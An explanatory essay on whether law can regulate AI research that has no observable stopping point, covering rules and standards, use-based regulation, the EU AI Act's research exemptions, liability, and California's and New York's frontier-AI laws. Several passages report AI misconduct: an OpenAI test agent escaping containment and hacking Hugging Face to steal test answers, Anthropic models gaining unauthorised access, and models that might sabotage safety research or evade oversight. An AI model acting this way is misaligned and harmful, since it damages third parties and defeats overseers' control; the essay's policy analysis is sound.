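# Can AI regulation work when research proceeds through mathematics and code that no law can easily mark as a stopping point?

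## Why a law needs a line, and why AI research does not supply one

AI regulation consists of the laws and official rules that govern how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Much of it deals with harm from systems already in use, such as a chatbot that defames somebody. A more disputed part would prevent dangerous systems from being built. To do that, legislators have to write a stopping point into law in advance, meaning an event after which the work must halt or may continue only with permission.

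Lawmakers rarely had trouble finding a stopping point for older dangerous technologies. A nuclear reactor, for example, has to be built before anyone can run it, and it is a large object at a known address. Much AI research, by contrast, consists of writing mathematics and editing code, and a harmless edit can look just like one with serious consequences. Many people therefore doubt that any legislature could write a law that stops dangerous AI research, even if it wanted to. Whether they are right depends largely on what the work involves.

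### From an idea to a trained model

A modern AI system is a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called model weights, determine how it behaves. Training sets the weights. In the simplest version, a computer measures the system's error on some data, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes and repeats. In symbols, the new w equals w − η × (the slope of the error at w), where w stands for the weights and η for the size of the step.

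A new idea in AI research is often a change to a line like that one. For example, a researcher might let η shrink as training goes on, or rearrange the function so that more of the arithmetic can happen at once. The idea starts on a whiteboard, and a programmer turns it into code, sometimes only a few lines. The team trains one small model with the change and another without it, then compares the two. If the result looks good, the team uses the change in a much larger run on many chips and tests the large model to find out what it can do.

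Nobody can skip the testing, for reasons that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, explained to the US Senate (Russell 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). For most of the field's history, he recounts, engineers assembled AI systems from parts they understood, and could usually predict whether a design change would help. That changed with deep learning, the method behind today's systems, which uses quintillions of tiny adjustments to produce a system that works well but that nobody can understand by reading it.

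Training also comes in phases, so a law that named "training" as its stopping point would have to specify which phase it meant. The version of ChatGPT that Russell described had 175 billion weights and first learned to predict the next word across several hundred billion words of text. In a second phase, it learned from conversations between pairs of paid people, one of whom played the machine. In a third, thousands of people ranked its answers, and the system learned to produce the kind they preferred. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on an international scientific assessment, lists work after the first phase as an increasing focus of improvement.

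Outsiders can detect a large training run more easily than the research that comes before it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that training a frontier model, one at or near the largest scale in use, may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips. A handful of factories make nearly all of these chips, and running so many takes a building and a great deal of electricity, so satellite pictures, power data and suppliers' paperwork can all reveal a large training run. The earlier research leaves no such trace. Barnett's best suggestion for monitoring it is to keep track of researchers and interview them regularly, which would not work in a country with a secret programme.

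The finished model is hard to detect too. It can run on a few chips, and the weights of the best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training leaves copies on many machines, and nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Large-scale training is therefore the only stage that is hard to hide.

Lawyers noticed this problem when models were much smaller. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, listed four features that make AI research hard to regulate. It is discreet, because it needs little visible infrastructure. It is diffuse, because people working on the same component may live far apart, and discrete, because people may write separate components years apart without coordinating. It is also opaque, because outsiders may be unable to work out how the result functions. Scherer's example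 was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code, to which nine people made nineteen changes on a single day in April 2015. Some of their profiles gave no location, and none of the nine could know who would use the library or what they would build with it.

### Research, development, internal use and release

For a legislator, "making AI" is at least four activities, though public argument tends to treat it as one. Research is the search for methods that work, and development is the use of those methods to build a particular system. Internal use begins when the developer's own staff put that system to work, and release begins when outsiders get access to it.

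The gaps between them can matter. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in internal use on 24 February 2026, according to an online summary titled *Claude Mythos Preview*. The public could read about the model's abilities six weeks later, when Anthropic published the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026), a long account of tests on the trained model. Even then, most people could not use the model. Anthropic gave access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software first.

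A law that applied only to release would not have covered those six weeks. Anthropic's own risk report on the model treats internal use as a danger in itself, because a model with wide access inside an organisation could tamper with its systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Release is also no longer a single event. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next generation explains that in September 2026 the company released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 with a different level of safeguards.

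### Rules, standards and timing

Legislators can write a rule, which draws a precise line, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, or a standard, which is vague on purpose, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) defines the difference by when the detail is supplied. Lawmakers supply it for a rule when they enact the law, while a court or agency supplies it for a standard after somebody has acted.

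Kaplow (1992) points out in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to write than standards but less for everyone who later has to interpret them. People are more likely to do what the law requires when they can cheaply find out how a rule applies to what they are about to do. But rules fit less well than standards, because a fixed line catches some harmless conduct and misses some harmful conduct.

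Whether a law is a rule or a standard is separate from whether it applies before or after harm. A standard can apply in advance, as when an agency refuses a licence to a company that has not taken reasonable care, and a rule can apply afterwards, as when a statute fixes the damages for a given injury. Law that applies afterwards has a large advantage here because nobody has to predict anything. A victim sues and a court looks at what happened.

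Scherer doubted that lawsuits after the fact would work smoothly for AI. If a system keeps learning after release, a court may decide that its designers could not have foreseen what it did, and the victim may get nothing. It is even harder to decide who should pay when many people contributed components. A lawsuit also cannot remedy the worst outcomes people worry about, such as permanent loss of control over AI systems. Those who take such outcomes seriously want law that applies beforehand, and the lack of a clear line makes such law hard to follow. A standard like "reasonable care" gives a researcher little help in judging whether a planned experiment is legal, because a rule helps only if it refers to something the researcher can observe.

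### The sceptical argument

McGinnis (2010) made an early version of the argument in *Accelerating AI*, calling it infeasible to give up or regulate the kinds of AI that people might consider harmful, largely because inhibiting AI would give military power to the worst governments. Russell (2019) made the version about mathematics in *Human Compatible*, writing that progress towards general-purpose AI happens mainly on whiteboards around the world and that "we don't know in advance which ideas and equations to ban". Even if we did know, he saw no reason to expect a ban to be enforceable or effective. He added that the people who make this progress are often working on something else. Research on game playing or medical diagnosis, for example, regularly yields techniques that turn out to be general.

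Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A law that acts before harm needs an observable event to mark its boundary.
2. The steps of AI research are ideas and code edits, and nobody knows their effect until somebody has trained and tested a system.
3. So research contains no such event.
4. So no law can regulate AI at its source.

Premise 2 has the best evidence. Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, yet the model became so good at finding software flaws that the company held back general release. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. An inspector who had read the training plan line by line might have found nothing about hacking. The premise allows for some foresight. A company that commits tens of thousands of chips to a run presumably expects a better model, but it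 can't tell in advance which abilities will come with it.

Premise 1 is weaker than it looks, because criminal law often draws the line at what people intend. The blogger tsvibt, who admits to knowing almost nothing about policy, makes this point about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024). Courts convict people of murder even though no one can directly observe the state of mind it requires. A company founded to build a nuclear bomb and destroy a city would presumably be shut down before it bought uranium, even if its staff had so far only done mathematics on a whiteboard. This seems right, and a law based on intent would cover a laboratory that advertises its plan to build AGI, but it would not cover Russell's researcher, who is trying to improve medical diagnosis and stumbles on something general.

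Most of the disagreement is over whether the conclusion follows. If an idea does nothing until somebody trains a system with it, the state can leave theoretical work alone and monitor the training. Scherer recognised this in 2016. He wrote that AI work could happen in a dorm room, but that if computing power proved crucial, the important advances would come from large, visible organisations that regulators could easily find. He also quoted McGinnis's remark that AI research was the work of "institutions no richer than colleges", and thought even that overstated the resources required. The remark no longer describes frontier training runs, though it may still hold for developing ideas.

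Barnett accepts premise 2 but draws the opposite lesson. He agrees that nobody knows what a system will be able to do before it is trained, and that there may be no clear sign before a point of no return. He concludes that governments should act early and leave a wide margin. Not knowing where the danger begins can be a reason to stop well short of it, though a wide margin also restricts a lot of work that would have done no harm.

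Russell never took the argument as far as some who repeat it. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* notes that the same book cites existing agreements on gene editing in answer to the claim that nobody can control research. In his 2023 testimony, Russell "strongly" disagreed that AI is impossible to regulate, and observed that nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches all have to meet safety criteria before anyone may deploy or sell them. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) reports that by October 2025 he had signed a public letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, until it could be done safely. That call is in slight tension with the passage about whiteboards, but the two are easier to reconcile if the ban applies to building the system and not to having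 the ideas.

### Four meanings of "no law can mark the point"

One difficulty is that people use the same sentence to make different objections. *Is effective regulation of AI possible?*, a commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, found three arguments in Scherer's article alone: one about definitions, one about law that acts after harm and one about law that acts before it. The sentence has four meanings worth distinguishing when it is applied to a ban or limit on research.

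The sentence may mean that nobody can define the stopping point. Russell conceded much of this when he told the Senate that "we do not know how to write down a useful safety criterion" that would exclude only the systems that threaten human existence, and that nobody can identify the earlier systems that would lead to them. Scherer was less troubled, because lawyers constantly write precise definitions for imprecise things and accept that the definitions fit badly. Legislators can also use an easily measured proxy for what they care about, such as the computing power used in training.

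Or it may mean that nobody could detect a violation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to ban the research, concede part of this in *Why a research ban?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that no law can stop scientists from thinking about better algorithms in private, and that some might form an underground network. But they expect that outlawing publication would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations, leaving the police to deal with the rest. The figure is a guess, but the reasoning behind it is more solid. Researchers need salaries and colleagues, and most want to publish, so a ban could slow the work considerably without catching everyone.

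A third objection is that the state has no right to enforce such a line even where it could. People write and publish equations and code, and an order forbidding publication in advance, known as prior restraint, may fail in court. Russell expressed the feeling behind this objection in 2019, when he imagined being told to stop: "How dare anyone tell me what I can and cannot think about?"

Finally, even a clear, visible and lawful line might not be enough. Firms might move abroad, as Scherer warned. Better methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 each year in the estimates Barnett cites. Even at the slowest rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 of the same chips in three years, for the same training time, and would be far easier to hide. And if AI systems come to do most AI research, rules aimed at human researchers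 will achieve much less.

Most people who accept that the line is hard to draw fall into one of four camps on what governments should do. The first would leave research alone and regulate uses and harms, often through existing law. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, shares this camp's suspicion of special technology laws, which he thinks replace long-standing principles with brittle rules. The second would regulate the few companies that build the largest models. The third would regulate computing power, because chips are easier to count than ideas. The fourth, which includes Yudkowsky and Soares, would restrict the research itself, and Barnett's plan combines this with limits on computing power.

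## The case for regulating uses and harms instead of research

People who want to regulate uses can accept nearly all the sceptical argument. They reply that if nobody can tell what an equation will lead to, the law should ignore equations and regulate what people do with the finished system. A swindler who clones somebody's voice, or a bank that turns down borrowers because of their race, has done something that a witness can describe and a court can judge.

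### General methods have no fixed purpose

A former regulatory lawyer makes the fullest version of this case in Good Science's *Regulating "AI" Is Confusing*, written during California's debate over a bill on large models. Today's AI systems consist of mathematics, software and data, and the same mathematics can help someone plan a mission to Mars or an attack on a nuclear power plant. The writer compares AI to spreadsheets, which fraudsters also use but for which nobody has proposed a national committee.

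One objection is that the human brain is also "just math" at some level, and it can produce terrible behaviour. The writer agrees and bases the strongest part of the argument on this comparison. No neuroscientist could draft a sensible rule about how synapses are arranged, so legislators regulate conduct instead, through criminal, environmental and securities law. Nobody knows how linear algebra produces harmful behaviour either, so a rule about linear algebra would probably miss the harm and block a lot of useful work.

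One weakness of the comparison is that criminal law restrains people partly because they fear prison, and nobody can imprison an AI system. A law about an AI system's behaviour has to hold some person or company responsible, and someone has to decide which.

Regulating harms also avoids having to define AI. *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), from the free-market think tank AEI, quotes Colorado's definition of an AI system and challenges readers to explain why it would not cover a light switch. It proposes technology-neutral law instead, which "punishes bad outcomes no matter the means", just as killing someone is illegal whether the killer uses a hammer, a car or a chatbot.

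Much of the law needed to regulate AI's uses and harms already exists. EPIC, a privacy organisation, says, "No law has an AI exemption." Wire fraud is a crime whether or not it involves a cloned voice, and the US Food and Drug Administration oversees algorithms that diagnose disease.

Some of these laws apply before anyone gets hurt. The Good Science writer praises a federal rule that makes it illegal to possess certain viruses and toxins, including Ebola and ricin, outside narrow research exceptions. That rule can set a workable stopping point because a virus has a name and a laboratory can test for it. No one could write a similar list of dangerous equations. But legislators also decided, in this case, that punishment afterwards was not enough for the worst harms. Someone could fairly ask why the law should not also restrict possession of the weights of a model that can hack into hospitals.

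### Howard's argument about released models

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai, gave this camp its best-known slogan with the title of his essay *Politicians can't change math* (Howard, 2024). In it he attacked the same Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed. Howard read the bill as requiring developers to declare, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no hazardous capability even after somebody changed up to 25 percent of its weights. He argued that nobody could honestly declare this about a model whose weights are public.

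Howard argues that anyone who receives a released model's weights can change them, so tests on the original give no guarantee about the altered version. He adds that changing fewer than 0.1 percent of the weights can transform a model's behaviour. He imagines a law that made microwave manufacturers answer for ovens that strangers had modified. Manufacturers would stop selling ovens, and people would have to take their dinner to a microwaving service. He expects that a similar law for AI would leave people able to use it only through companies such as OpenAI.

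Howard would instead outlaw particular uses, such as election interference and discriminatory screening of job applicants. As an alternative, he would accept making developers responsible for what others do with an unmodified model.

Howard is right that nobody can guarantee a released model's safety, but this gives only limited support to regulating uses instead of research. His point applies to releasing weights, and a legislature could still restrict development at a company that never releases any. Most safety law requires reasonable care, not certainty, and a developer can at least estimate how hard it would be to strip out a model's safeguards. If nobody can make a released model safe or recall it, that is also a decent reason not to release a dangerous one. Howard more or less concedes this when he tells readers to choose between an assurance of safety and open access, though he chooses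 access himself.

By 2026, critics of regulating AI research faced a broader proposal. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would outlaw superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, responded that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). He called those benefits "already tangible" and many of the worst risks "speculative", and said that China would carry on whatever the United States did.

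Castro wants safety research and testing to continue alongside development but does not propose rules on uses, so his statement supports only the case for leaving research alone. His contrast between tangible benefits and speculative risks also does not settle the question, because a risk nobody has yet observed may still be large, and a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a benefit people already enjoy. The point about China is harder to answer for anyone who proposes a ban only in the United States.

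### Where the EU's research exemptions end

The European Union has put part of this approach into law. Most duties in its AI Act apply when someone places a system on the market, puts it into service or uses it, although makers of general-purpose models have separate duties. Two exemptions protect research to support innovation and freedom of science, according to the Act's *Recital 25*.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any system or model before it reaches the market or enters service. Both provisions are in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. The 2026 amendments did not change the wording of Article 2(6), as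 a marked-up copy from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) confirms.

Under Article 2(8), a laboratory in Paris can try out a new idea on small models without needing permission under the Act. It must still obey other EU law, and the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The exemption ends when the laboratory puts a system into service, which the Act defines to include supplying it "for own use in the Union".

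Those words may bring internal use under the Act. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, written at the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) argues that the Act applies once a developer's own staff in the EU start using a system. On this reading, a general-purpose model counts as on the market as soon as it forms part of such a system. Pistillo calls the question open, and some of the text supports the opposite reading. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 would also exempt a company that uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

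Article 2(6) can still apply after a system enters service, but only if scientific research is the system's sole purpose, so a commercial chatbot that also helps scientists does not qualify. Research aimed at a product does not qualify either, and Recital 25 exempts it only until the product goes into service. The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would count as scientific research, but finding ways to use AI chips more efficiently would not.

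AI has no obvious equivalent to a one-tonne limit, and plenty of pure science is enormous, as at the particle physics laboratory CERN. Purpose is also hard to pin down, because a company may base its next commercial model on a scientific result. Interested parties have asked the European Commission for clearer guidance on the exemptions. The EU draws its clearest line at first use. Russell's problem of the unforeseeable idea applies again where the Act tries to separate one kind of research from another.

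### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

The other main tool is liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused. Under negligence, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Product liability covers defects in things a business supplies, and the victim often doesn't have to prove carelessness.

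American courts will probably keep applying negligence law to AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see the technology as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove that a company was careless, while the industry is still working out what careful practice looks like. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

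Anat Lior, of Drexel University, is less worried than Scherer about opacity. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software. This seems right for red lights, where everyone knows what the car should have done, but it helps less when a system does something nobody had thought to forbid. Axios reports an Australian case in which a user asked an AI agent for a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The user, the company that built the agent, the model's developer and the cloud provider could each blame the others.

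In Europe, a new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI, and victims do not have to prove that the maker was careless. Only individuals can claim, so a company whose servers were damaged by an AI system would need to use another law. By default, the maker has a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence could matter a good deal for AI, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

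The largest test of existing law is in American state courts. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Eight more states filed suits on 14 October. The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them.

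These suits are good evidence for regulating uses and harms. A judge doesn't need to define AI or understand a model's weights to decide whether a company misled parents, and the sums at stake may be large. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that in August Meta settled similar claims over social media for $18 billion and agreed to stronger safety measures for children.

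### How expected damages change a developer's choice

Most of the benefit of liability should come from cases that never reach a court, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. In an invented example, a developer wants to test how well a new model can hack. It can run the test on an ordinary network or spend $25 million on a properly isolated one. If the model escaped, it would cost other people $1 billion.

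| | Ordinary network | Isolated network |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of isolation | $0 | $25 million |
| Chance of escape | 5% | 1% |
| Expected harm to others | $50 million | $10 million |
| Total cost | $50 million | $35 million |

Without liability, the developer saves $25 million by using the ordinary network. If it has to pay for the harm, isolation is $15 million cheaper.

The type of liability also affects whether the developer runs the test. Suppose the test is worth $30 million to the developer and nothing to anyone else. Under negligence, a developer that pays for isolation has taken reasonable care and owes nothing if the model escapes anyway, so it spends $25 million and runs the test. Under strict liability, it would also bear the remaining $10 million of expected harm, so it cancels. Cancelling is the better outcome because the test costs $35 million in total, including expected harm,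 and is worth only $30 million.

In general, the developer pays for a precaution when

cost < (fall in the chance of harm) × (chance of having to pay) × (the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller).

Each term on the right can remove the developer's financial reason for isolation. If victims win only half the time, isolation saves the developer an expected $20 million, less than the $25 million it costs. A start-up with $100 million in assets can't lose more than that, so isolation saves it only $4 million, and it will use the ordinary network.

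Big companies face the same limit when the harm is large enough. The Florida Attorney General (2026) puts OpenAI's valuation at more than $850 billion. If a firm of that size had a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, a $6 billion precaution that halved the chance would be worth $50 billion to the world but at most $4.25 billion to the firm. A firm that counts only its own money would not buy it. Even the $4.25 billion figure is generous, because a valuation is not cash and would collapse after such a disaster. Compulsory insurance would help with the start-up, but insurers can also run out of money.

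### When the harm cannot be undone

Some disasters would leave nobody to sue or no court to hear the case. A company can expect to pay no damages for those, however rich it is, which is the main reason people who fear losing control of AI do not want to rely on lawsuits. Idaho's complaint, as quoted by Fortune, already lists "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" among the harms from OpenAI's conduct, though consumer-protection law seems poorly suited to a threat of that kind.

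Defenders can reply that smaller incidents will probably come first, and that each one makes the law stricter. In Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, legal experts similarly argue that if AI agents hack into other companies more often, plaintiffs will find it easier to show that the next break-in was foreseeable. This works if the warnings arrive in time and resemble the disaster that follows, but neither is guaranteed.

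Courts can also order a company to stop before harm occurs, and Florida has asked for such an order against OpenAI's current practices. This is a better reply, but it removes much of liability's appeal, which was that no one had to decide which activities are too dangerous. A judge who halts an activity because of the harm it might cause has to make that decision.

### Damage before anything is on sale

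In July 2026, an AI agent did serious damage during an internal test at OpenAI. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen colleagues described the incident in a letter to the company, drawing on press coverage and the victim's technical report. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skill of an agent that ran on two of its models, one of them unreleased, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity. The agent was supposed to have no internet access, but it exploited a software flaw to get out and spent several days breaking into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 hostile actions. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that within weeks Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during security tests.

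A law that covered only products on sale would have missed the unreleased model. Negligence law has no such gap, because an injured bystander can sue without having bought anything. A lawyer writing on Mondaq suggests that running such models without filters, in an environment that failed to contain them, begins to look like a lack of reasonable care. Criminal law fits less well, because the main US computer-crime statute requires intent and no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. The law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in the British equivalent, which dates from 1990, and asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing such a system should be an offence.

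State officials have tried to stretch existing laws. Alabama is investigating OpenAI under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), and Iowa's October suit includes a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. In the August letter, the fifteen attorneys general went further and asked OpenAI to stop all internal tests of this kind "unless and until" it could show that it could run them safely. This was a request, not an order, but officials whose job is to enforce ordinary law were proposing what amounted to a stopping point in the middle of research.

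Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act might well have exempted a similar test of an unreleased model. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, but the Act defines that as testing outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data, and an accidental escape does not obviously count.

Liability also depends on somebody noticing the harm. According to the attorneys general, OpenAI did not know that its agent had escaped until Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. Hugging Face had its own security staff and a reason to complain. If a model instead corrupted its developer's safety research, which Anthropic considers possible in its risk report, no outsider would have suffered a loss yet, so nobody would sue. Use-based law could cover that case only by counting a company's own experiments as a use, and it would then be regulating research.

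## The case for regulating the companies that build the largest models

A law that applies to AI companies themselves can cover their internal experiments without judging the ideas behind them. Anyone may think of a better training method, but using it to build a frontier model costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later joined the White House, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, estimate that only five to ten American firms do this. They argue that the law should focus on these firms rather than on their models or what people do with them.

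### Starting from the firm

Every regulatory law has a trigger, the fact that brings someone under it. As an illustration, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a trigger of more than $1 billion a year in spending on research and development of general-purpose AI. An official can check that figure against a company's accounts without understanding the research. The sample wording defines the research by its aim of producing models that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, so the EU's difficulty with purpose partly remains, but a company spending that much would struggle to hide its aim.

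The paper's main argument is that AI developers should be regulated like banks. Much financial regulation applies to a bank as a whole, because its products can become dangerous overnight if its procedures fail. Regulators approve medicines one at a time, by contrast, because a medicine doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because many of the risks don't come from any single model. For example, a developer might hire a saboteur, or create a serious danger by connecting a very capable agent to another of its models that can provide knowledge of biological weapons.

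Another of their examples bears directly on the sceptical argument. Suppose a company discovers an algorithm that would let a hostile state build extremely powerful models. A legislature could hardly describe such algorithms in advance, and foreign spies might learn from a good description what to steal. But the legislature can require the company to guard its secrets, whatever they are, because the company presumably knows which of its ideas are valuable.

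Regulating the company answers only part of the objection, because it settles who has to obey but not when anyone has to stop. Ball and Ramakrishnan present their proposal as a framework that could include very different duties, from publishing information to accepting supervision as close as a nuclear plant's. So far, American states have mostly chosen to require companies to publish information.

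### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. This makes the law a hybrid of model-based and company-based regulation.

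A gap in the revenue test would let a start-up with billions from investors but hardly any sales avoid the main duties, though Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but the clause that sets the fines mentions only large developers.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". This document explains how the company decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside evaluators. The law leaves the content to the company. It does define the catastrophic risks that the framework must address: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.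 The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 requires the company to publish a report summarising its risk assessments when it gives outsiders access to a new frontier model. Giving the model to its own staff does not count, so the law would not have required a report during the six weeks when Anthropic was using Claude Mythos Preview internally.

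The framework must cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. These rules go further than a law about products, but a model could still be in use inside a company for weeks before the state learned of it.

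New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in amended form in March 2026, copies most of this. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the differences.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Time to report if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
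| Filing needed before developing a frontier model | None | Disclosure statement |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Special protection for staff who report dangers | Yes | No |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This is a real stopping point, and developers can easily tell whether they have crossed it because it depends entirely on paperwork. But the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and nothing in it concerns safety. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

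The original RAISE Act also prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which it defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers removed this prohibition in the March amendments.

A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of any large developer's annual revenue. The developer in the earlier example would not spend $25 million on an isolated network to avoid one such fine. The laws probably work more through embarrassment, and because anyone who later sues can use a company's published promises as evidence.

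SB 53 also missed the most serious incident of its first year. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not apply when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind it, considers this a mistake. The reason seems to be the law's definitions. A developer has to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures somebody, and damage to property generally counts only above $1 billion. A model deceiving its developer can be reportable without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The law therefore mostly leaves companies free not to report an escape that hurts nobody, even though such an escape may be the most useful warning a regulator could get.

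### How an if-then commitment works

The part of a framework that can stop a company is usually an if-then commitment: if a model is found to have a particular dangerous ability, the company will put particular safeguards in place before going further. The idea is older than the state laws. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from when GPT-4 was new, would have had developers stop work together when tests revealed dangerous abilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 percent of whom thought laboratories should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities.

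With such a commitment, the company doesn't have to predict what training will produce. It trains the model, tests it and then applies the rule. The drawback is that the dangerous model already exists when the rule takes effect.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 shows how much depends on the wording of a safety commitment. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated "high" in this category, and the company released it without those safeguards.

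The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California law. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The two readings give different answers for only one kind of model:

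| What the tests show | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber risk and long-range autonomy | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| High cyber risk, no long-range autonomy | Safeguards | No safeguards |
| No high cyber risk | No safeguards | No safeguards |

OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex belonged in the middle row, but also that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

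So a commitment needs to specify who bears the burden of proof. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its model has long-range autonomy. Its test never raises a false alarm but misses the ability one time in five. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability anyway is

(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8 percent.

On the same evidence, a company would need the safeguards under a rule that applied "unless the company can put the chance below 5 percent," but not under one that applied "if tests show autonomy."

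By making companies' promises enforceable, SB 53 also gives their lawyers a reason to make frameworks vaguer, because a company can more easily dispute that it broke a vague promise. The ban on misleading statements may limit this. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the alleged breach was embarrassing because the law required so little: "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

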